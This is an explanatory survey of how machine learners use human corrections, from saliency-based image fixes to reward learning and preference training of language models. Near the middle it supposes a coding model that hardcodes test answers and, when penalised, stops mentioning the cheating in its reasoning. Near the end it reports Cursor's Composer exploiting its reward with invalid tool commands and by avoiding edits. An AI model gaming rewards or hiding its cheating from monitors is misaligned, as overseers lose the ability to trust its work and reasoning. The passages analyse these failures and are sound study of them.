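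The study shows that keywords are a quicker way to state a topic, but it was not designed to compare the quality of the resulting models. The document interface had no search function, so people had to open documents one by one to find suitable examples. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a search box might have removed much of the difference.

Keywords also need checking. In a second task with product reviews, a participant used "bag" to define a group for accessories and found that the group included reviews of dog bags. The participant moved those reviews to Exclude, and could do this only because KeySI shows users the documents before learning from them.

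### Marking the irrelevant part of an example

A person can't correct an image classifier by dragging a bar for "snow", because its inputs are pixels and no single pixel means snow. But they can point to the snow in a photograph. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, used this idea to extend active learning, and called the result explanatory interactive learning. The learner chooses an example, predicts its label and highlights the parts that contributed most to the prediction. The teacher then checks both the prediction and the highlighting, which can lead to three cases:

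- **The prediction is right for the right reasons.** The teacher does nothing.
- **The prediction is wrong.** The teacher gives the correct label, as in ordinary active learning, and does not have to correct the explanation.
- **The prediction is right for the wrong reasons.** The teacher marks the highlighted parts that are irrelevant.

Only the third case is new, and a learner that picks the examples it is least certain about may rarely present it. A classifier that identifies wolves by snow will be confident about a wolf in the snow, so the learner is unlikely to pick that photograph. Teso and Kersting suggest instead picking examples whose explanations would be informative, but leave this to later work.

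When the teacher marks part of an example, the program makes several counterexamples, which are copies that differ only in that part and keep the original label. If the teacher marks the snow behind a wolf, the copies might show the same wolf in front of grass, sand or random colours. The program can also replace the marked part with the matching part of another example from the same class, but this would not help if all the photographs of wolves had snow in that place.

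A small linear classifier shows why the method works. Suppose its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ describes the animal and x₂ the background. Two copies of an image with the same x₁ but different x₂ have scores that differ by w₂ times the difference in x₂. If both copies must get the same score, w₂ has to be zero. In practice, training only requires both scores to be on the right side of the boundary, so the counterexamples push w₂ towards zero but don't require it to be exactly zero.

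Corrections like these can show a learner which rule to use when the labels fit more than one. Teso and Kersting used images of 25 coloured pixels with two possible rules. One rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other that three pixels in the top row all had different colours. In every image, either both rules held or neither did, so a learner could get all the labels right with either one. They chose one rule and had a program mark every highlighted pixel that did not belong to it. A linear classifier designed to use few features moved towards the chosen rule. A standard version, which can spread its weight over many features, hardly responded because it could go on using both rules.

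They also tested counterexamples on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch indicated the label, while in the test images it was random. A neural network trained without corrections got 97% of the training images right but only 48% of the test images. One counterexample per training image raised test accuracy to 82% and three raised it to 85%, but five gave no further improvement.

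The teacher in both tests was a program with exact information about which pixels were irrelevant, and it marked all of them without a mistake. In the clothing test it corrected every training image. A person would correct far fewer images and would miss some of the irrelevant parts. The experiments therefore show that a learner can use such corrections, but they do not test how well people can supply them.

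### Penalising the wrong reasons

Instead of adding examples, a program can penalise the network during training for relying on the parts the teacher has marked. Andrew Ross and others introduced this method in 2017. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, adapted it for image classifiers that find diseased plants. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

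L = −Σ_n Σ_k c_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂h_nd Σ_k c_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For image n and class k, y is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, ŷ is the probability the network gives that class, and c adjusts for classes with few examples. The third term is also standard and discourages large values of θ, the network's weights.

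The middle term penalises wrong reasons. A is the teacher's mask, which is 1 at positions marked irrelevant and 0 everywhere else. The values h come from the network's last convolutional layer, whose output still records where things are in the image. The derivative is a gradient like the one in a saliency map, but taken with respect to h instead of the pixels. Multiplying by A removes the gradients at positions the teacher has not marked.

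For example, suppose the gradient is 0.5 on a leaf and 2 on the background, and the teacher has marked the background. The middle term is λ₁ × (0² + 2²), or 4λ₁. If training halves the background's gradient to 1, the term falls to λ₁. The leaf is unmarked, so it adds nothing, however large its gradient. λ₁ sets how much reasons matter compared with answers, and Ross and his co-authors recommend choosing it so that the terms for reasons and answers are of similar size.

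This method requires a model with gradients, such as a neural network, while counterexamples work with any classifier. Like gradient-based saliency maps, it can miss a part of the input that affects the prediction, so a network could reduce the penalty and still depend on the background.

### Diseased leaves on jelly

Schramowski and colleagues cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some of them infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They placed the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. A neural network distinguished healthy from infected leaves with 99% accuracy. The high accuracy was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

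Saliency maps showed that, for infected leaves, the network relied on the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, which was enough to identify them in these photographs but would not help in a field.

A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one decision into a mask for every image and retrained the network with the gradient penalty. The new saliency maps highlighted only leaf tissue, and often the spots.

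All the original test images had the same telltale agar, so Schramowski and colleagues also tested the network on versions with the background replaced. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
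| Background replaced by the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

On the original images, the correction appears to have made the network worse, and a teacher who looked only at this result might have undone it. Another classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. Correcting it also reduced test accuracy, from 78% to 73%, because the test photographs had the tag too. A drop in accuracy can also mean that the correction removed something useful. To tell which explanation is right, the teacher needs test images without the shortcut.

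The corrected network did better with both replacement backgrounds, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, since it was 32 percentage points with one and six with the other. The altered images also don't look like real photographs of leaves in other surroundings.

The correction did not fully work with ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, because the network still used the background whatever settings the researchers tried. Their explanation is that the most useful differences between healthy and infected leaves lie at wavelengths an ordinary camera doesn't record. Piater's teacher had a similar problem with patches of roof and foliage whose features were identical. Telling a learner what to ignore helps only if the rest of the input contains enough information to get the answer right.

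### Judging altered images

The plant physiologist could see the agar in every photograph and knew it was irrelevant. A teacher may not suspect the shortcut, or may be looking at images that don't contain it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use an image generator to deal with both problems. Their method has four steps:

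1. The generator alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the correct answer has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the program adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier retrains, and the process repeats.

The teacher has to know the subject but doesn't have to guess what the classifier relies on. If adding a hospital tag to an X-ray changed the diagnosis, the generator could add a tag to an X-ray that had none, which no saliency map can do.

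One of their tests used microscope images of follicles, the structures in the ovary that contain egg cells. Researchers count them in rats to find out whether a chemical is toxic. An early, "primordial" follicle has a single flat layer of cells around the egg, while a growing follicle has extra layers and tends to be larger. In the set of 1,507 images, a classifier that used only size would be right about 82% of the time.

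To expose this, Bender and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for large and small follicles of each kind, then averaged the four results. A classifier based only on size would score 50%. The original network scored 65.9%, and their method raised this to 83.9%. Before the correction, the generator changed the network's answer by making follicles larger or smaller, but afterwards it had to change the layers of cells.

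In this test, the teacher was another neural network. Human teachers took part only in an experiment with artificial images, where the task was to judge the brightness of a square and ignore the background. One round of their feedback improved the classifier, though less than feedback from a network trained on data without the shortcut. When a program accepted and rejected images at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the teachers' judgement and not just from the extra images. Anyone can see whether a square has become brighter, but it takes an expert to decide whether an altered follicle has gained a layer of cells, and the study did not test how accurately or quickly experts can do this.

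The results also depend heavily on the generator. On the images of squares, the best generator raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, while two others left it at 51.1%. The teacher can't correct a shortcut if the generator can't produce the change that would reveal it.

Bender and colleagues decide when to stop training by the share of altered images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. Ordinary validation accuracy would be a poor guide, for the same reason it fell when Schramowski's group corrected their network. A high share means that most changes that alter the classifier's answer also alter the correct answer.

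### Corrections that change only the display

In their survey, Teso and colleagues classify these methods by how the program uses a correction. It can edit the model's parameters, add training data, add a penalty during training, or leave the model unchanged and adjust its output. The choice affects how much a teacher can conclude from an explanation that looks better after the correction.

In EluciDebug, the bars display the numbers the classifier calculates with, so moving a bar necessarily changes the classifier. Counterexamples train the network to give the right answer, such as classifying the wolf correctly on grass, and the saliency map changes as a side effect. The gradient penalty changes the explanation directly, on the assumption that the answers will change too. Schramowski and colleagues list this assumption, which requires an explanation that faithfully describes the model.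 If the explanation is unfaithful, training can improve it without changing what the answer depends on, so their test with the replaced background is better evidence than the new saliency maps.

The risk is greater with a language model's written reasoning, because the model writes the explanation itself and can learn to write a different one. Suppose a coding model sometimes passes tests by writing in the expected answers instead of fixing the program, and training penalises any reasoning that mentions this cheating. The model can reduce the penalty by cheating less often or by no longer writing about it.

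Suppose the model cheats on 40 of 100 tasks before training and mentions the cheating in its reasoning on 30 of them. If it still cheats on 40 tasks after training but mentions it on only 5, someone who reads the reasoning will find 5 cases and may conclude that the training has worked. To find the other 35, they would have to examine the programs the model wrote.

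## Rewards, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections for learning agents

A teacher can mark each of an email classifier's answers right or wrong. But a robot cleaning a kitchen takes hundreds of actions in a row, and the teacher may dislike the result without knowing which action caused it.

An agent is a program that takes actions. At each step it is in some state, such as a position in a room, and its policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one trip from the door to the sink. A reward is a number for how good a step is, and a trajectory's reward is the total over its steps. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

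In a game, a programmer can often use the score as the reward. Housework has no score, and it is easy to write a reward formula that gets it wrong. If the formula rewards an empty worktop, the robot may throw away the toaster to clear it. Researchers therefore try to learn the reward from people, who can praise the agent, compare two trajectories, demonstrate the task, correct a movement or switch the agent off. The agent has to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and it can get them wrong even when people know exactly what they want.

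### Praise meant as an instruction

In 2008, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal reported an experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. As Amershi and colleagues describe it, participants gave rewards by dragging the mouse. A longer drag gave a larger reward, and the direction made it positive or negative. Participants could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The researchers told participants that they could not instruct the robot to take a particular action.

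People tried to guide the robot's next action by rewarding objects they wanted it to use, such as an empty bowl within its reach. But a standard reinforcement learner treats a reward as a judgement of what the agent has just done. If the robot had just put an egg back on the shelf, praise for the bowl would teach it to put eggs back. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the interface and the algorithm to let people guide future actions, and the robot learned significantly better.

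The meaning of a reward can also change during a session. The MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, reports that people changed how they gave rewards as their mental model of the robot improved. A learner that interprets rewards the same way throughout a session will probably misread some of them.

### Why praise can keep an agent from its goal

People also give more praise than criticism. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked at the first quarter of Thomaz and Breazeal's training sessions, when the robot was generally at its worst, and found that 16 of the 18 people still gave more positive rewards than negative ones. In Knox and Stone's own earlier experiments, 46 people trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. For 45 of them, the positive rewards added up to more than the negative ones.

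This can stop an agent from finishing its task. Suppose a person is teaching an agent to walk to a door ten steps away, and reaching the door ends the session. The person gives +1 for every step towards it, so the agent earns 10 by arriving. The agent could instead walk in a three-step loop. The person gives −1 when it turns away from the door and +1 for each of the two steps that bring it back, for a net gain of 1 per loop. After 33 steps the agent has earned 11, and it can keep going. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore never reach the door. A bigger reward for arriving doesn't help, because the loop eventually earns more than any fixed amount.

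Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They tested it with data from 19 people who had trained the simulated car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed. For each person, they fitted a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward that person would give for any action in any state. They then trained new agents on these predictions, with up to 400 steps per attempt. When the agents maximised total reward, none of the 19 reached the top in the last 500 attempts, the worst possible result. They still collected more predicted reward than agents that considered only the next step. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed agents, and all five moved in circuits.

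### Two ways to fix it

One solution is to give future rewards less weight. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, sets that weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 90% of its value, a reward two steps ahead for 81%, and so on. The table applies this to the agent walking to the door.

| Discount factor | Value of walking to the door | Value of looping forever |
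|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |

At 0.9 the agent goes to the door, but at 0.99 it loops. In the car experiment, 18 of the 19 agents still got the worst possible result at 0.99.

Programmers who write their own reward formulas rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that researchers whose agents learned from human reward had mostly chosen values between 0.7 and 0.9, or even 0, and that nobody had pointed out the pattern. One group had used 0.99, but its agent took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13% of its value.

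However, a short-sighted agent learns which actions people praise, but not what the actions are for. If a table blocks its usual path to the door, nothing it has learned would lead it to look for another route. An agent that takes future rewards into account could find one, because it would have learned that reaching the door is valuable.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried another solution, in which the task never ends. When the agent reaches the door, it returns to the start and continues collecting rewards. Repeatedly walking to the door now earns 1 point per step, compared with a third of a point per step for the loop. The agent can therefore value future rewards and still go to the door. In several user studies, agents trained this way learned successfully, and Amershi and colleagues add that they coped better with changes to their surroundings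 than short-sighted agents did.

This works best when the program can recalculate the value of every state, as it can in a small grid. In a larger task, it may have to concentrate on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone imitated this restriction, the bias towards praise caused problems again, even though the task never ended.

People might also reward a far-sighted agent differently. The 19 people in the car experiment had trained agents that considered only immediate reward, and Knox and Stone suspect that people adapt to the agent they are training. In their 2014 paper, which includes four new user studies, Knox and Stone reach the same conclusion about tasks that end at a goal.

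### Treating feedback as a choice

In both examples, the learner treated each reward as a score for the last action, to be added to the other scores. People may instead reward an agent according to how well it does compared with their expectations, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) cite evidence for this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Someone might praise a beginner's clumsy attempt and criticise the same attempt a week later.

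Jeon and colleagues propose one way to interpret many kinds of feedback. The learner assumes that the person chose their feedback from a set of options, called the choice set, and that each option stands for some behaviour by the agent. People usually choose the option that stands for better behaviour, but not always. The probability that they choose option c is

P(c) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

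Here R(c) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably people choose the better option. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best option. The word-picking study in *Beyond Labels* used the same formula.

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour each option stands for |
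|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories the person sees | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Staying still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
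| Praise or criticism | Praise or criticise | What the agent did, or what the person expected it to do |

The formula stays the same for each type of feedback, except for the options included in the sum. For a comparison between trajectories A and B, the probability of choosing A is exp(β · R(A)) / (exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))). For a demonstration, the sum has a term for every possible trajectory, and for a correction, it has a term for every possible push. Switching the agent off is a comparison between stopping and continuing, so its probability is exp(β · R(stop)) / (exp(β · R(stop)) + exp(β · R(continue))).

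Suppose a person sees a robot take two routes to a door, one across a rug and one around it, and the route around the rug is better by 1 point. If β is 1, the person picks the better route with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%. If β is 5, the probability is 99.3%.

The learner uses the same numbers to infer the reward from the person's choice. Suppose it considers two possible rewards equally likely at first. Under one, the person wants to protect the rug, and the route around it is better by 1 point. Under the other, they are in a hurry, and the route across is better by 1 point. If they pick the route around, the learner's probability that they want to protect the rug rises from 50% to 73% with a β of 1, or to 99.3% with a β of 5.

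The choice set, meaning the options a person could have chosen, determines what the learner can find out from their feedback. Jeon and colleagues show this with an agent crossing a grid. A comparison between two routes that both reach the goal provides no information about whether the goal matters. Neither does a correction, because it changes the route but keeps its start and end. A demonstration does provide this information, because its choice set includes routes that never reach the goal.

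A robot can also learn from spoken instructions that a person could have given but didn't. It could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still. But someone who wanted that could have said "Stay there", so the robot can infer that they want it to move.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using this formula. If the learner knows only that people's choices are, on average, within a certain distance of the best one, many sets of probabilities would fit, and this formula gives the one that assumes the least beyond that. It is a reasonable default, but people's actual mistakes may follow a different pattern.

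### When the assumed choice is wrong

A wrong β can be harmless. Suppose a person picks the route around the rug in 73 of 100 comparisons. A learner that assumes a β of 1 infers that this route is better by 1 point, while a learner that assumes 5 infers 0.2 points. If the true β is 1 and the second learner assumes 5 for every comparison, all its rewards are five times too small, but the best route still has the highest reward.

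The mistake matters when the learner combines answers that differ in reliability. Suppose a careful person, with a β of 5, prefers the route around the rug, and the learner then gets three answers for the route across from someone in a hurry, with a β of 1. The two possible rewards are the same as before, and both people judge by the same one. Each answer multiplies the odds that the chosen route is better by e to the power of β, so the careful answer counts for e⁵ and the three hurried ones for e³ in total. The odds are e² to 1, or an 88% chance, that the route around is better. If the learner assumes a β of 1 for everyone, that chance falls to 12%, and it would send the robot across the rug.

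A wrong choice set can mislead the learner even if the person is perfectly reliable. Suppose a person demonstrates the route around the rug because a chair is blocking the other route. The learner doesn't know about the chair and treats the demonstration as a choice between two routes. With a β of 5, it becomes 99.3% sure that the person wants to protect the rug. It should have stayed at 50%, because the person had only one option.

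Corrections have a similar problem. Say a person wants a robot arm to pass 10 centimetres further from a laptop, but from where they are standing can push it only 5. If the learner assumes the person could have pushed it any distance, it infers that 5 centimetres is better than 10. Jeon and colleagues describe an alternative in which the learner infers only that the new trajectory is better than the old one. The choice set then has just two options, and the learner can still find out later that 10 centimetres is better. But it learns less when the person did push the arm exactly where they wanted it.

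Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the learner may end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand, but they did not measure how wrong the model would have to be.

People also choose which kind of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues suggest learning from that choice too. Someone who switched a robot off when they could have nudged it probably thought a nudge would not be enough. But this inference adds the assumption that the person chose for that reason, when they may just have been closer to the switch.

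### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms of feedback on ten simulated tasks. In six, the agent learned to move a body such as a two-legged walker or a four-legged "ant". One task used a robot arm, and in the other three a car had to merge, drive on a highway or cross a roundabout.

No people took part. A program that knew the true reward generated about 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback, mostly on stretches of up to 50 steps:

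- **Ratings** gave each stretch a score from 1 to 10 according to its true reward.
- **Comparisons** picked the better of two stretches, leaving out pairs that were nearly equal.
- **Demonstrations** came from agents already trained on the true reward.
- **Corrections** paired a stretch with a better one by a trained agent from the same starting point.
- **Descriptions** grouped similar states and actions, and gave the average true reward of each group.
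- **Descriptive preferences** picked the better of two such groups.

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then used each model to train agents. Comparisons are the usual choice in this field, including for training language models, but other forms often did as well or better. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best for the swimmer. In three environments, some forms of feedback produced agents as good as those trained on the true reward, but the ant and swimmer agents were significantly worse.

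Descriptions may work well because they give the learner more information about the reward. A comparison reduces up to 100 steps to one bit, and a rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. A description gives a precise number for a small group of states and actions, so 10,000 of them give the learner something close to a table of the true reward. A person would probably struggle to fill in such a table for a walking robot, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

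The researchers also added errors to the feedback. These considerably weakened the match between the learned reward and the true one for ratings and comparisons, but affected descriptions less. Moderate error sometimes even produced better agents, especially with corrections. But the experiment applied comparable amounts of error to all the forms, so it can't show which form people would get wrong most often. The researchers recommend measuring this with people.

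A close match between the learned and true rewards did not guarantee a good agent. For the ant, the learned rewards matched well, but the agents performed poorly. For the humanoid body, agents did nearly as well as the experts even though the match was weak. Testing the reward model therefore cannot replace testing the agent itself.

The researchers could not list every trajectory a demonstrator could have shown, so they paired each demonstration with some other behaviour and treated the demonstration as the winner of the comparison. Pairing the same demonstrations with random behaviour worked better than pairing them with other imperfect attempts, which shows that the assumed choice set matters in practice.

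Combining the forms of feedback had mixed results. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single form for the running body HalfCheetah, but the result was average or worse for the two-legged walker. In earlier trials with HalfCheetah, combinations without corrections did better than those with them. Adding more kinds of feedback does not always help, and the learner may need a way to identify which kinds are reliable.

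### Few answers or unlimited answers

The experiment gave every form of feedback the same fixed, very large budget. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked how much an agent could learn from each form with a small budget and with no limit. They assume the person giving feedback is perfectly reliable, so each answer rules out every reward inconsistent with it.

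For example, suppose a robot can take three routes. Route A is clean, route B crosses one square of rug, and route C crosses two squares of mud. The reward is an unknown weight for each square of rug plus an unknown weight for each square of mud. The person prefers A to B and B to C. If every direction for the pair of weights is equally likely at first, the feedback leaves the following share of the possibilities:

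| Feedback | Possible weights left |
|---|---|
| One comparison | 50% |
| One demonstration of route A | 25% |
| All three comparisons | 18% |

When a person demonstrates route A rather than route B or C, the demonstration shows that A is better than both, so it gives the learner the same information as two comparisons. But however often the person demonstrates A, the learner can't find out whether B is better than C, which it will need to know if a chair blocks A.

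Larian and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons can show anything that reliable demonstrations, corrections or uses of the off switch can, because each of these is a restricted comparison. A demonstration compares the best trajectory with the others from the same starting point. A correction compares two trajectories from the same starting point, and switching off compares a trajectory with a version of itself that stops early. Comparisons can also rank two mediocre trajectories, or two that start in different places, so with unlimited answers they leave fewer possible rewards than any of the other three forms.

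The proofs need several assumptions besides unlimited and reliable answers. The reward must be a weighted sum of features that the learner already knows, such as squares of rug and mud. The task must include at least one ranking that the other form of feedback can't reveal. For corrections, this requires at least two starting points, since with only one, unlimited corrections could show everything that comparisons could. As printed, the formula for switching off treats stopping as the better option at every moment of every trajectory, but the result holds only if the formula is restricted to moments when stopping is better.

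Unlimited comparisons would also demand a lot of people. Ranking 1,000 trajectories takes at least 8,530 answers if the learner can't infer any of them from the features. At five seconds per answer, a person would have to work for nearly 12 hours without making a mistake.

The order changes with small budgets. When the researchers allowed five answers of each kind in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most and switching off narrowed them the least. Jeon and colleagues had found something similar with a program that selected whichever kind of feedback was expected to be most informative. It requested demonstrations early, when it had little information, and comparisons later, to settle the details.

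Which questions a learner asks can matter more than what form they take. In one task, an agent had to cross a room without touching lava. When questions were picked at random, the agent learned more from being switched off than from comparisons, because the simulated person tended to switch it off just before it reached the lava, while random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

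Some questions can't be asked in a given environment. A robot trained in a house with no mud can't learn from feedback how bad mud is, and may make the wrong choice elsewhere. Larian and colleagues also prove this, and wrote a program that first selects a few varied environments and then the most useful feedback within them. They measured how much true reward agents lost in ten new environments by following the learned reward. In a simple grid world, agents trained with the program's selections lost nothing with any of the four forms of feedback. Agents trained with the same number of randomly chosen questions did worse every time.

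The program chose so well because it already had the true reward, whereas a learner in real use can only estimate which environments and questions would help. People might still be able to use the general advice, for instance by demonstrating a task in two different kitchens instead of twice in the same one.

### What each form asks of a person

These results are based on the number of answers people gave, but giving a demonstration and clicking on one of two videos take very different amounts of work. In an earlier paper, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for comparing types of feedback. They surveyed 141 papers and identified nine ways in which feedback can differ, such as whether people volunteer it or wait to be asked. They also list seven qualities of good feedback, including being easy to give,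 consistent and informative for the learner.

Metz and colleagues expect demonstrations and descriptions to take the most concentration and to be the least consistent, since the person has to invent a whole trajectory and could do it differently each time. A correction starts from something the agent did, which narrows the possibilities. Comparisons are probably the most consistent, because the person only has to choose between two options. Volunteering feedback takes more attention than answering questions, because the person has to notice the right moment. These expectations are based on the literature, and Metz and colleagues did not test them in an experiment.

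Cakmak and Thomaz's timings are consistent with part of this, since people took much longer to give a demonstration than a label. But comparisons also take time, because the person has to watch both trajectories first. In the example with the rug and the mud, one demonstration was worth two comparisons. If each route takes 10 seconds, the two comparisons require watching 40 seconds of video, while someone who can steer the robot well could demonstrate the best route in 10 seconds.

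Hardly anyone could move all the joints of a humanoid robot to make it walk, but most people can see which of two robots walks better. The most useful form of feedback therefore depends on the person as well as the task. The framework suggests asking experts for demonstrations or descriptions when a task needs rare knowledge, because their time is expensive and each answer can contain more information. If almost anyone can judge the task, a simple, cheap question may be better.

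When people can choose how to teach an agent, they seem to prefer giving demonstrations or examples before feedback. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Kaochar and others in which people taught a simulated drone whose responses were controlled by a hidden person. The teachers could demonstrate a task, give feedback on what the drone did or provide an example of a concept. Nobody taught only by feedback, and people generally used it after the other methods. Jeon and colleagues' program chose roughly the same order, but for different reasons.

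When people can choose whether to respond, the learner also has to interpret silence, which Metz and colleagues point out may mean agreement. A person who watches a household robot for an hour and comments twice has probably picked out the best and worst moments. A learner that treats those two comments as typical will misjudge the hour as a whole, but one that treats every silent minute as approval will be wrong whenever the person wasn't paying attention.

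### Changing the learner or the interface

When people's feedback doesn't fit the learner's assumptions, a designer can change either the feedback or the learner. Knox and Stone argue for changing the learner. They accept that people can follow instructions and adapt to the algorithm they are training. But to prevent the looping problem, a person would have to ensure that no circuit in the task earned more praise than criticism, which would be a very unnatural way to teach. They suspect that some algorithms won't work with human rewards even after instruction and practice.

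Changing the interface can be easier. The cake-baking robot improved once people had a proper way to tell it what to do next, though this also required a change to the algorithm. The MIT Media Lab's summary suggests that a robot should look at the object it is about to use, so that people can see what it will do and reward it accordingly. If the robot looks at the bowl, people have less need to give a reward for the bowl before the robot uses it.

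An interface can also make the choice set explicit. If a person has to pick one of two equally good trajectories, the choice is arbitrary, but the learner may treat it as a preference. A "no difference" button would prevent this. In the example with the blocked route, the program could show the demonstrator both routes and have them mark which were possible. This would take a few extra seconds, but without it the learner assigned a 99.3% probability to a conclusion it had no evidence for.

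It is harder to tell from a button press how reliable an answer is. Metz and colleagues suggest letting people indicate how certain they are, for example with a slider, and recording signs of hesitation, such as a long response time. The learner could then give the careful person's answer more weight than the three hurried ones, instead of using the same β for everyone. This works only if people who say they are certain are right more often. Someone who has misunderstood the task may be completely certain, and the learner would then give the most weight to the worst answer.

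## Ratings, edits and written comments as feedback to language models

A language model is an agent in the sense of the previous section. Its actions are the words it writes, and a trajectory is a complete answer. People can rate an answer, edit it or describe its faults in writing, but in most products this feedback doesn't change the model immediately.

### From a choice to an update

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to turn people's judgements into changes in a language model. It has four steps:

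1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. A reward model trains on many such choices, learning to give the chosen answer a higher score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer at 1 and the rejected one at 1.5. With a β of 1, the comparison formula from the previous section gives the person's choice a probability of 38%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probabilities it gives to this choice and thousands of others. In step 4, the reward model scores answers that nobody has read, so a mistake about what people prefer can affect answers well beyond those they rated. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

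This is a loop, but developers usually collect the choices in large batches. The person who made a choice seldom sees its effect, whereas a Crayons user who painted a bad stroke saw the damage within seconds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, often with many small changes combined in one update. By Amershi and colleagues' definition, such updates are neither rapid nor focused.

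### Correcting a model within a conversation

A correction inside a conversation works at once. If someone writes "shorter, please", the next answer is usually shorter, because the model takes the whole conversation as its input. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that the improvement is lost once the feedback is no longer in the input. Some systems save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, which can preserve a correction without changing the weights.

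Correcting a chatbot during a conversation is the part of using it that feels most like using Crayons, which can mislead people. Each correction lasts only as long as its conversation, but someone who has corrected the same mistake in ten conversations may believe they are training the model.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, often changes the weights of its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on programmers' decisions about whether to accept its suggestions.

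In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15 and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The training method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

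The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

The company later used a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent, and produced a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They also describe two ways the model exploited the reward. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to avoid bad scores on difficult tasks by issuing invalid commands. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making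 risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

These loops are fast, but the programmers press Tab because they want the code, not to teach the model. Their feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour, so a bug that appears a week later comes too late to count against the edit that caused it.

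### What a rating, an edit and a comment convey

Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback. A teacher who compares two explanations of a scientific concept may prefer one because its vocabulary suits younger pupils, but the choice doesn't record that reason. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) suggest also asking for the reason, although they note that it is hard to build free text into a model's training.

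| Feedback | What it conveys | How it can become an update |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the person liked the answer as a whole | Training makes the answer more or less likely, or a reward model learns to predict the rating |
| Edit | What the person wanted instead, and where | The edited and original versions form a preference pair |
| Written comment | What is wrong, and sometimes why | A model revises the answer to follow the comment, and the two versions form a pair |

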